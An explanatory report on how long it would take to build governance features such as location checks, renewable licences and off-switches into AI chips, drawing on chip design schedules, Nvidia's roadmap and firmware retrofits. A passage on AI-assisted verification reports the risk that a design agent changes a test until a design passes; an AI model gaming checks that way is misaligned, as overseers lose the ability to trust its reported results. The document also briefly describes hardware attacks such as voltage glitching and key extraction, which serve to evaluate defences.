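# Lead times for building governance features into the world's AI chips

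## What governance features on chips are, and why they arrive late

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Most AI chips are in data centres, where companies connect thousands of them to work on one job. A governance feature is a function built into or attached to a chip that lets someone verify or limit who uses the chip, where, and for what. Governments and researchers have proposed several, mostly to catch smuggling or to check that developers follow rules on large AI projects. The strongest versions need changes to the chip itself, and chips with those changes would then take years to make up most of the world's stock.

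Hardware attracts interest because anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, whereas a chip is a physical object that only a few companies know how to make. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in the machines that manufacturers need. They note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones, cars and ordinary computers.

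In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out the idea of "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They observed that much of the technology it needs already exists. Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial security of this kind mostly protects an owner from outsiders, whereas a governance feature may have to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to tamper with it.

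### What the features do and who wants them

Proving where a chip is takes little more than a clock and a secret key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip returns a reply signed with its own key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres and a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers together can narrow the area further. This is enough to show that a chip is in Portugal rather than China, for example, without revealing what its owner is doing with it. The check fails if the owner can extract the key and load it onto another device in the permitted place, which could answer the challenges for the chip.

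A renewable licence works like a prepaid meter. The chip measures its own work, for example by counting clock cycles, and runs at full speed until it has used the amount its licence allows. It then slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence includes a serial number to prevent reuse and the identity of one chip to prevent its use on others. Intel already does something similar for commercial reasons through its On Demand service, which sells customers licences to unlock functions in chips they own.

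Other features report or limit computation. A chip could sign a record of how much work it did on a training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model), which an inspector could compare with what the developer declared. A chip could also block fast connections to more than a set number of other chips. Training the most advanced models has required very large connected clusters, so this cap would constrain that training without affecting smaller jobs. However, methods for training across slow connections are improving, which makes the cap less effective.

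Export-control enforcers have the most immediate use for these features. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). In one case the report describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it must include undetected smuggling.

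The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for computation and have had no independent technical way to check them. A signed record from the chips would let domestic regulators check these figures independently.

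Governance features would need to be most secure when used to verify a treaty, because the possible cheat is a state with its own laboratories and intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Its low-technology approach is to send inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras, which could begin immediately if both governments let the inspectors in. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. According to the accompanying notes, the limited security of current chips means that centralising them is the only feasible option today, short of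 destroying them. Secure governance features would make a less drastic treaty possible.

### Four places to put a feature

How soon a feature can be ready depends heavily on where engineers put it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes four places, and features that can be ready sooner are generally easier to defeat.

Software features run on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips. They are the fastest to deploy but the weakest, because an owner can run different software. They may still be good enough for some purposes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only location check looks feasible and fairly cheap in the near future.

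Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip. If the maker cooperates, an update can quickly reach chips that have already been sold. Firmware is harder to replace than software because the chip normally accepts only code with the maker's cryptographic signature. It is still vulnerable to physical attack. For example, an attacker can disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

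Attached hardware is a separate device that technicians add to a finished machine, for instance in a spare slot or in place of the existing network card. It takes longer than firmware because someone has to design, build and install it. It can offer better protection, provided the owner cannot unplug or bypass it.

The fourth place to put a governance feature is on the chip itself or its circuit board. An integrated feature is one that designers build in before manufacture. It offers the best security and the fullest view of what the chip is doing. It is also the slowest option, since it probably takes years of preparation for each type of chip and doesn't cover chips that already exist. The first three options are all retrofits, which add a governance feature to a chip after manufacture.

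Protection against physical interference is partly a separate choice. Tamper-evident hardware lets inspectors see signs of interference, like the seals they put on nuclear material. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to resist interference, and some designs would permanently disable the chip if they detected an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what a chip has done, since a country that broke the seals on thousands of chips would expect inspectors to notice. Tamper evidence is not enough to guarantee a promise about future use, because a government that no longer minded being caught could break the seals and keep using the chips.

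The features most useful for treaties tend to be the least ready. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by technical maturity and found that physical inspection and cloud companies' records were usable now, while on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still needed research and development. A government can therefore have a weak feature soon, but would have to wait for one it could trust to work against another state.

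### From a law to a working feature

The wait for an integrated feature has three parts. One is legal lead time, which runs from the passage of a mandate until the responsible agency has turned it into a requirement that chipmakers can build to. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip smuggling, was still under negotiation in November 2026. Based on the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), its legal lead time could be up to a year. The time a bill spends in the legislature before it passes is additional.

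Design lead time is the time between the decision to add a governance feature and the first volume shipments of chips that have it. It includes engineering, testing and manufacture.

Diffusion time then runs from those first shipments until chips with the feature make up a chosen share of the installed base, meaning all AI chips in service at a given time. Old chips stay in use after a new model goes on sale. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a significant part of the world's computing power would at first stay outside any hardware regime, and that part would shrink as new chips spread.

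A new chip can do the work of several old ones, so the installed base is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. Coverage is the share of the installed base's computing power that has a working governance feature, and the uncovered remainder is the amount that lacks one. Even at 80% coverage, an installed base of 50 million H100-equivalents would have an uncovered remainder of 10 million. O'Gara and colleagues gave 100,000 H100s as the rough scale on which leading developers trained their models, so the remainder would equal a hundred such clusters.

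Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature passes a law in January 2027 requiring a licence module inside every new AI chip. The agency in charge publishes its final technical requirement in January 2028. Chipmakers begin work that day and ship the first chips with the module in volume in January 2031. By January 2034 these chips provide 80% of the world's AI computing power, the government's target. The total lead time is seven years: one for the technical requirement, three for design and three for diffusion.

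Some of this can overlap. If chipmakers start designing from a draft of the requirement when the law passes and adjust the details later, they save the year they would have spent waiting.

| Step in the imaginary case | Each step waits for the last | Design begins when the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Final requirement | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| First volume shipments | January 2031 | January 2030 |
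| 80% coverage | January 2034 | January 2033 |
| Total lead time | 7 years | 6 years |

The saving carries a risk, since a late change to the requirement could force engineers to redo part of the design.

Chipmakers could save more time by installing suitable hardware before any law specifies what it must do. The CNAS report notes that security features can be built into chips and brought into use later. Chips with a dormant module could spread through the installed base while politicians argued, and a firmware update could activate the module afterwards. Diffusion would then overlap with the legal stage, or even come before it. Design and diffusion overlap much less. One company's chips can start to spread while a rival is still designing its own, but each chip adds to coverage only once it has been built, shipped and switched on.

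The durations in the imaginary case are round numbers, but plausible ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design work and the displacement of older chips from advanced AI development would together take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites CNAS figures of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Neither range includes time for the law, and both are rough. The design part of Petrie and Aarne's range runs from one year to four, partly because Nvidia does not publish its engineering timelines. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie likewise says, without giving numbers, that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take longer still to displace old ones.

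The effect of these delays on policy depends on the need date, the date by which a government or treaty body must be able to rely on the feature. In the imaginary case with no overlap, the new chips would be only a year into their spread by a need date of January 2032. To meet that date, the law would have had to pass in January 2025, two years earlier than it did. So how early must a mandate pass, given realistic estimates of how long each step takes and how much a retrofit can do in the meantime?

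If governance features won't be needed for many years, the case for starting now could be stronger or weaker. If dangerous AI is two years away, a feature that takes six years will arrive too late, and the money would do more good in firmware or inspections. If it is ten years away, the feature can arrive in time, but a government could also wait a few years, learn more about what it needs to control, and perhaps still have the feature in time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that companies are making more and more chips without these features, so each year of waiting adds to the hardware that is harder to govern. Petrie and Aarne add that developers may still be using the data centres of 2025–2030 after 2030, even if transformative AI comes several years later, so they wanted their own design ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

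## How long it takes to design a feature into a new chip

The imaginary case above allowed three years for design, which is about how long a new AI chip takes. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the chip-design company Verkor, puts the work before tape-out (the release of the final design for manufacture) at 18 to 36 months. That work costs more than $400 million and occupies hundreds of people, who usually start from an existing design. Manufacture and testing then take most of another year.

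A governance feature inside a chip must go through the same steps as the rest of the chip. Its lead time therefore depends on how far along the chip is when someone decides to add the feature, and on how strong an attacker the feature must withstand.

### From specification to volume production

Work begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how much power it may draw and when it must go on sale. For the licence module in the imaginary case, the specification would cover who may issue licences, how long each one lasts, what the chip does when a licence runs out and what kind of attacker the module must resist.

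Architects then divide the chip into blocks and give each block an area, a power budget and connections to its neighbours. They also decide at this stage where the licence module goes. Putting it on the path between the processor and its memory makes it harder to bypass than putting it elsewhere, because the processor then cannot work without it.

Logic designers next write code that describes what each circuit does in every clock cycle. Verification engineers work alongside them, simulating the circuits on huge numbers of inputs and proving some properties mathematically. Verification is usually the biggest job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a chip project in which verification and debugging take 35% of the total time, while specification and logic design together take 15%. Verification matters more for chips than testing does for most software,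 because a chip's circuits can't be changed after sale. For a licence module, the engineers must also consider inputs that only a dishonest customer would send.

In physical design, engineers use software to place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check that every signal arrives on time. After tape-out, the manufacturer makes a set of masks, the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of one set at over $30 million for the 2-nanometre process.

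Fabrication builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer. It takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association account cited by Wang. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory and takes a few more weeks.

Engineers test the first samples across a range of temperatures, voltages and workloads, and often find faults. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of custom-chip projects had fully successful first samples, and 75% ran late. A vendor sponsored the survey, which covered many kinds of chip, so the rates for AI chips may differ. A serious fault requires a re-spin, in which the designers correct the chip, buy new masks and wait for another fabrication run.

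The schedule below is illustrative, but it fits the published totals.

| Step | Months from the start | What it takes to add a licence module at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0–4 | A few pages of requirements |
| Architecture | 3–9 | Area, power and connections for one more block |
| Logic design | 8–20 | A new block and changes to its neighbours |
| Verification | 9–24 | A repeat of many tests that the chip has already passed |
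| Physical design | 15–24 | Moving other blocks and checking signal timing again |
| Tape-out | 24 | A delayed release |
| Fabrication and packaging of samples | 24–29 | New masks and another fabrication run |
| Testing of samples | 29–33 | The same, plus a repeat of the tests |
| First volume shipments | 36 | Too late for chips already made |
| Re-spin, if necessary | Adds about 6 | A chance to add a small feature |

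To meet this schedule, the manufacturer has to start volume production before testing ends, because the production wafers also take months to make. Companies accept the risk of scrapping some of those wafers.

### How late a feature can join

A new feature is easy to add until the architects settle the layout of blocks, roughly nine months into this schedule. After that, the difficulty depends on how much finished work engineers must redo. Wang points out that the size of a change is a poor guide to this. Altering one line of code can disrupt timing across the whole chip if the signal it controls reaches many circuits, while a complete rewrite of a self-contained block may leave the tests of other blocks valid.

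The off-switch in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is much harder to add late in a chip's design than a self-contained licence module with few connections. It scatters thousands of small security blocks through the chip, and each one stops some essential operation, such as routing data, unless it has recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, and chip designers routinely buy circuit designs from other companies. Putting the blocks where signals have time to spare, as Petrie suggests, would help, but engineers would still have to verify every operation that depends on a block and check its timing.

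Designers often leave spare transistors on a chip so that they can correct small faults after tape-out by changing only the wiring layers, which lets the manufacturer reuse most of the masks. A licence module with its own cryptography is probably too large to add this way.

### Why Nvidia can launch a chip every year

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia releases a new architecture every couple of years and updates its AI chips every year. If each chip takes three years and one comes out every year, about three are in development at any time. Architects can begin the next chip while their colleagues are still verifying the last one. Updates between new architectures also take less work because they reuse much of the previous architecture.

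Nvidia's current roadmap has Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026). Rubin is already selling in volume, and the platform built around it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

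Nvidia's Feynman chip is two years away, but many of its main features are settled. Nvidia first put 2028 on its public roadmap in 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), and it has since said that the chip will use stacked dies and custom memory. In July, Mujtaba reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (2026) that Intel was close to winning some of Feynman's manufacturing and packaging, though neither company had confirmed the deal. If the report is right, Nvidia was choosing manufacturers about two years before launch. That choice limits later changes, because engineers design a chip around one factory's process.

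Counting back three years from the end of each chip's launch year gives a rough idea of which chips a decision in December 2026 could still affect.

| Chip | Launch | Likely stage in December 2026 | What Nvidia could still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2026 | On sale | Retrofits |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Around tape-out | Retrofits, perhaps a small change to the circuit board |
| Feynman | 2028 | Logic design and verification | A ready-made, self-contained block |
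| Updated Feynman | 2029, if the rhythm holds | Start of specification | A licence module designed for the chip |
| Next architecture | 2030, if the rhythm holds | Early ideas | Security blocks throughout the chip |

A feature chosen now could be included in Nvidia's Feynman chip only if it already exists and needs few connections to the rest of the chip. A 2029 update to Feynman would be a safer target. Nvidia has announced nothing after Feynman, but The Next Platform considers a "Feynman Ultra" likely. The 2029 chip would inherit most of its structure from Feynman, so a feature that changes the architecture itself would probably have to wait until 2030.

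Missing a deadline by a month can therefore delay a feature by far more than a month. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay whose estimates are counted from early 2026, notes that an integrated feature can be added only when the chip cycle allows. If a company releases one chip a year, a feature chosen at a random time would have to wait six months on average for the next chance to be included. A feature that needs a new architecture would wait a year on average, and up to two. To avoid these delays, legislators would have to time a technical requirement to the chip designers' schedules, and AMD, Google and other designers each have their own.

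Launch dates can also slip for reasons unrelated to the chip. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a finding by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had delayed a new rack by a year. The cause was the large circuit board that connects the machines inside the rack. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive replied that the roadmap was intact but did not address the rack. Features on the circuit board are quicker to design than features on the chip, but they have physical problems of their own, which can also cause delays.

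### What the published estimates assume

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of technical work. It was fairly optimistic because firms could extend existing functions to build the hardened security module it proposes, which blocks the chip unless its firmware and licence are up to date. CNAS saw protection against physical tampering as the main difficulty.

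The figure covers development work, not the time until the result ships. A firm that finished its research in 18 months might still have to wait for a chip at the right stage, unless it had reserved space for the module during the research.

The time also depends on the attacker. CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, few owners would seriously try to cheat, and firmware that uses a chip's existing security features may be enough. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that this firmware would take months to develop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) similarly allows about three months for a firmware prototype and six for a sturdier version. The covert setting calls for tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections, and the open setting calls for tamper-proof hardware.

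For full tamper-proofing, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* takes a figure of 4 to 8 years from a table in the CNAS report, then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024. This seems to conflict with CNAS's summary, which includes tamper-proofing in the work that could take 18 months to 4 years. The most likely explanation is that the table separates a minimal solution from an ideal one, and the summary describes adequate but less than ideal security. Ansari treats 18 months to 4 years as enough for full implementation. A government that wants to stop smugglers can reasonably plan on the shorter range, but it would be safer to assume the longer one for a treaty between rival states.

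Petrie and Aarne instead estimated how long it might take to change all leading accelerator designs, counting from the day a manufacturer begins active work. They give little evidence for their range of 1 to 4 years, citing some sources that say major changes to Nvidia's architecture take three years from design to rollout. Four years is plausible for the slowest manufacturer, or for one that needs a re-spin. One year looks too short for a feature on the chip itself. In the schedule above, volume shipments come a year after tape-out, so the feature would have to be complete and verified on the day work began. One year is more plausible for a change to the circuit board.

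Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than either. They allow 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to fill the world's stock. If design alone takes three years, their upper limit leaves two years for everything else.

All of these estimates assume that someone is paying for the work, but the most secure features have little funding. Petrie and Aarne's own proposal combines a separate processor, which checks what the AI chip is doing, with an enclosure that detects intruders. Its developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and related projects received about $4 million, a hundredth of what it costs to develop one new chip. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, progress then stalled and no such project was active by early 2026, although a few start-ups were working on tamper protection.

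An enclosure must resist attack, let heat escape, fit standard racks and leave room for maintenance. Petrie and Aarne think that its cost should stay within 1 or 2% in typical cases. O'Gara and colleagues add that a false alarm could interrupt a training run, so owners would first want proof of high reliability. They regard features that need major changes to the chip as less promising because such features could take several years to reach production.

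### How quickly chipmakers fixed Spectre and Meltdown

The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws offer a test of these estimates because chipmakers had to change their silicon quickly. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the result, but the discarded work leaves traces in memory that let an attacker infer passwords and other secrets. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and it became public in January 2018.

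| Date | Event | Months since the report |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google informs the chipmakers | 0 |
| January 2018 | Intel's first firmware patches reach users | 7 |
| March 2018 | Intel has patches for all its processors from the previous five years | 9 |
| August 2018 | Intel launches laptop processors with a Meltdown fix in silicon | 14 |
| April 2019 | Intel launches its main server processors with fixes in silicon | 22 |
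| July 2019 | AMD launches processors with Spectre protection in silicon | 25 |

Firmware fixes were faster than silicon fixes, as the estimates would predict, but in January 2018 Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some patches because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Silicon fixes took at least 14 months, and nearly two years for data-centre processors, around the bottom of CNAS's range.

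Intel had nearly ideal conditions. Its first corrected chips were revisions of existing designs, and its engineers had a precise description of the fault. Customers were demanding a fix, and no one had to wait for a law. A licence module, by contrast, would be a new function that many customers would rather not have. About two years is therefore closer to a minimum for a data-centre chip than to a typical time.

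The first fixes were also incomplete. Intel's 2018 chips blocked Meltdown in hardware but still relied on firmware and software to protect against Spectre. In March 2022, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found a way around some of the Spectre protections that Intel and Arm had since built into their processors. Governance features would face similar scrutiny from people with much more to gain. CNAS recommends public prizes for finding weaknesses and a gradual rollout, starting where a failure would do less harm. A government might have to wait until long after the first shipments before it could trust a new feature to withstand attacks by another state.

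### What AI can shorten

AI is already speeding up the early steps. In a test that Krishna and colleagues published in May 2026, Verkor's AI agents designed a small accelerator in 80 hours from a research paper, existing software and a short set of instructions. They chose the architecture, wrote and verified the logic, and laid the design out for an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other circuits. Five months earlier, the company's previous system had taken 12 hours to design a simple processor, and the new one could handle tasks 80 times larger.

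Two of the agents' other projects are closer to the work a governance feature requires. In one, the agents designed a fast encryption circuit, and in the other, they added a major function to an existing network switch. They needed much more detailed instructions for the switch than for the designs they made from scratch.

Krishna and colleagues' accelerator is still far from a data-centre chip. They estimate that it would cover 5.7 square millimetres in an older manufacturing process, whereas an H100 covers about 800. Nobody had manufactured it. The agents had instructions to leave out all error handling, and a shortage of simulation servers limited the tests to short inputs. More servers would allow tests on longer inputs, but a security module would need error handling because attackers deliberately cause errors.

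Software vendors report large gains too. Wang cites claims by Cadence of up to tenfold productivity on some design tasks and by Synopsys of up to fiftyfold faster work towards verified logic. These apply to selected tasks, so they do not translate directly into a shorter project. To see what they might add up to, Wang divides a project into stages. If stage *i* takes a share *w* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, and new checks add a fraction *h*, then

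new time ÷ old time = *h* + sum of (*wᵢ* ÷ *sᵢ*)

Wang's middle scenario for 2027–2031 makes specification and logic design four times faster and verification twice as fast. The later stages gain much less.

| Stage | Share of original time | Speed-up | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and logic design | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical design | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
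| Fabrication and packaging | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing of finished chips | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Extra checks | – | – | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 68% |

A three-year project would then take just over two years. It would take about 31 months with Wang's cautious assumptions and 18 with the most ambitious ones. These inputs are all hypothetical, and they could prove too low for design and verification, where AI is improving fastest. But chipmakers might use the time they save to design more complicated chips and keep the same launch dates.

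Reusing existing parts would save time without any advance in AI. Petrie and Aarne recommend building on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the small security processor that checks a chip's firmware. Another advantage of open designs is that a rival government can inspect them. The H100 also has counters that record how much arithmetic it performs, which Ansari regards as the cheapest starting point for metering. But these counters are weak against a determined owner, because they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them.

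The feature could also go on a chiplet, a small separate piece of silicon that shares a package with the main processor. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for AI hardware, predicts that reusable chiplets and AI-assisted design will shorten hardware cycles dramatically. A governance chiplet could be developed on its own schedule and used by several chipmakers. Each chipmaker would still have to leave space and connections for it and ensure that the main processor can't work without it.

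AI-assisted verification has a particular weakness when security is the aim. Wang warns that an agent may misread a requirement and then write tests that share the mistake, or change a test until the design passes. Wang proposes keeping the tests and acceptance rules out of the agent's control. A treaty partner would presumably also want its own engineers or AI to check the module, which could use up some of the time saved.

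AI would speed up fabrication much less. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster, but the factory still has to process each wafer one layer at a time. Wang cites an industry analysis that found AI raised equipment throughput by 3 to 5% in selected uses. Even in the most ambitious scenario, fabrication and packaging time falls by only 9%, and the time to test finished chips falls by a third. Some of those tests run the hardware for long periods under heat and stress.

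According to Wang's figures, fabrication, packaging and testing take up 30% of a project, or about 11 months of a three-year cycle. If AI eliminated all the earlier work but left these stages unchanged, a feature decided on in December 2026 would still not ship in volume before November 2027. A single re-spin would push that date into 2028.

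## What can be added to chips already in use

A retrofit avoids the wait for new chips. It needs no tape-out, and if it consists only of code, it can spread as fast as owners install it. For example, Intel's firmware patches for Spectre and Meltdown protected existing processors more than a year before its first server processors with fixes in silicon came out. The silicon fixes helped only customers who bought the new processors.

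A retrofit has to work with the security hardware already built into the chip, and it usually depends on the owner's cooperation. Code can be released within months, while hardware attached to the chips may take from months to several years. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks, for export controls alone, that a government could introduce in about a year.

### Checking a chip's location with software

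The fastest retrofit is the location check, in which the time a chip takes to reply to a trusted server sets an upper limit on its distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a cloud company says its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. A trusted server in Singapore sends one of the chips a challenge and gets its reply 4 milliseconds later. Light could cover 1,200 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Hainan, the large island in the far south of China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

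The chip may be only 50 kilometres away. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. If the cable is 100 kilometres long, the signal spends 1 millisecond travelling there and back, and network equipment and the chip's own calculation take up the other 3. These delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The test can tolerate a lot of delay, because any reply within 13 milliseconds would still rule out Hainan. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

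A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since a busy network could also cause the delay. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

GPS is more precise than the delay method, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The delay method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, mentioned in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

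### What Nvidia's own tool does

In 2025 Nvidia introduced its own monitoring software, which it first described as an optional service for data-centre operators who wanted to save power and find failing parts. The customer installs a small open-source program on the machines that manage the chips, and the program sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia's developer site also lists attestation, a cryptographic check on a chip's integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates a chip's location from the data sent to Nvidia and from signal delays.

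What the tool can do depends on the age of the chip, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*.

| Nvidia generation | First launched | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 2020 | No | No |
| Hopper (H100) | 2022 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Hopper chips seem to lack attestation through the service only because Nvidia doesn't support it. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100, a Hopper chip, at manufacture, and the chip can sign reports about its own state. An update to the service could perhaps extend attestation to Hopper chips.

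On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, about enough for one large training cluster. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that declined (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

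Fleet Intelligence reached 100,000 chips about a year after launch, long before a new chip design could have reached the market. But the program only monitors chips. If Nvidia found from the data that a chip had been smuggled to China, it could not switch the chip off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A smuggler would also have little reason to install the program.

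### What CSET found about methods and cost

The most thorough assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared geolocation, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by post, judging whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only delay-based location checks and in-person inspections met all four criteria.

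To compare the costs of inspections and delay-based checks, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, Feldgoise told Tavenner. Delay-based checks also scale better to large numbers of chips. Inspections are still necessary, because a failed check is only a lead and someone has to find out what happened to the chip.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS sounded more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two estimates probably cover different things. The IAPS system needs only code and a few dozen trusted servers, while CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, a single body that knows where every chip should be, and inspectors to follow up leads.

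The researchers also think that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from another nearby. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia without triggering an alert. A well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip in China appear to be in a permitted country.

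CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, first let each company choose its own method of checking chip locations. Companies could then begin checking before the agency settled on a single standard. After a testing period, the agency could make one method compulsory or keep letting companies choose.

### Adding a licence requirement through firmware

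Firmware can go further than monitoring software and restrict what a chip does. To issue an update, the manufacturer computes a hash of the new code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the hash with a secret private key. The chip computes the hash too, checks the signature with the matching public key, and rejects the code if the check fails. Many chips also store a version number and reject anything older, so an owner cannot reinstall firmware that lacks the new restriction.

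An update could add a licence requirement to a chip built without one. In one design Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The chip's existing hardware may be enough to run the licensing code. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and they say that one group of these has full access to the chip's memory.

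A licence is a short signed message, so the chip needs no internet connection. A military laboratory could bring licences in by hand or through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Each licence can also specify a minimum firmware version, so if licences last three months, an owner can delay a new rule by three months at most. Licences that expire sooner would shorten this delay but give operators more work.

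If the chip measures use by counting clock cycles instead of time, an owner could leave it idle and save the allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

An owner who expects a restriction can keep the old firmware, because nothing on an existing chip forces them to install the first update. Once that update is installed, each licence can require the next one. The manufacturer has some leverage over customers who want repairs, software support or the next generation of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Such pressure could persuade a legitimate business to install the update, but is unlikely to persuade someone who bought smuggled chips or a government preparing to break a treaty.

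The manufacturer must also agree, because the chip accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed. Nvidia has stressed that its monitoring software contains no kill switch, and a licence requirement would come close to being one. A treaty body would worry that one company or country could switch off everyone else's chips. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor enforcing the rules should accept an update only if enough parties have signed it, for example four governments out of six. The manufacturer would have to give up its sole control over signing before this rule could be added to existing chips.

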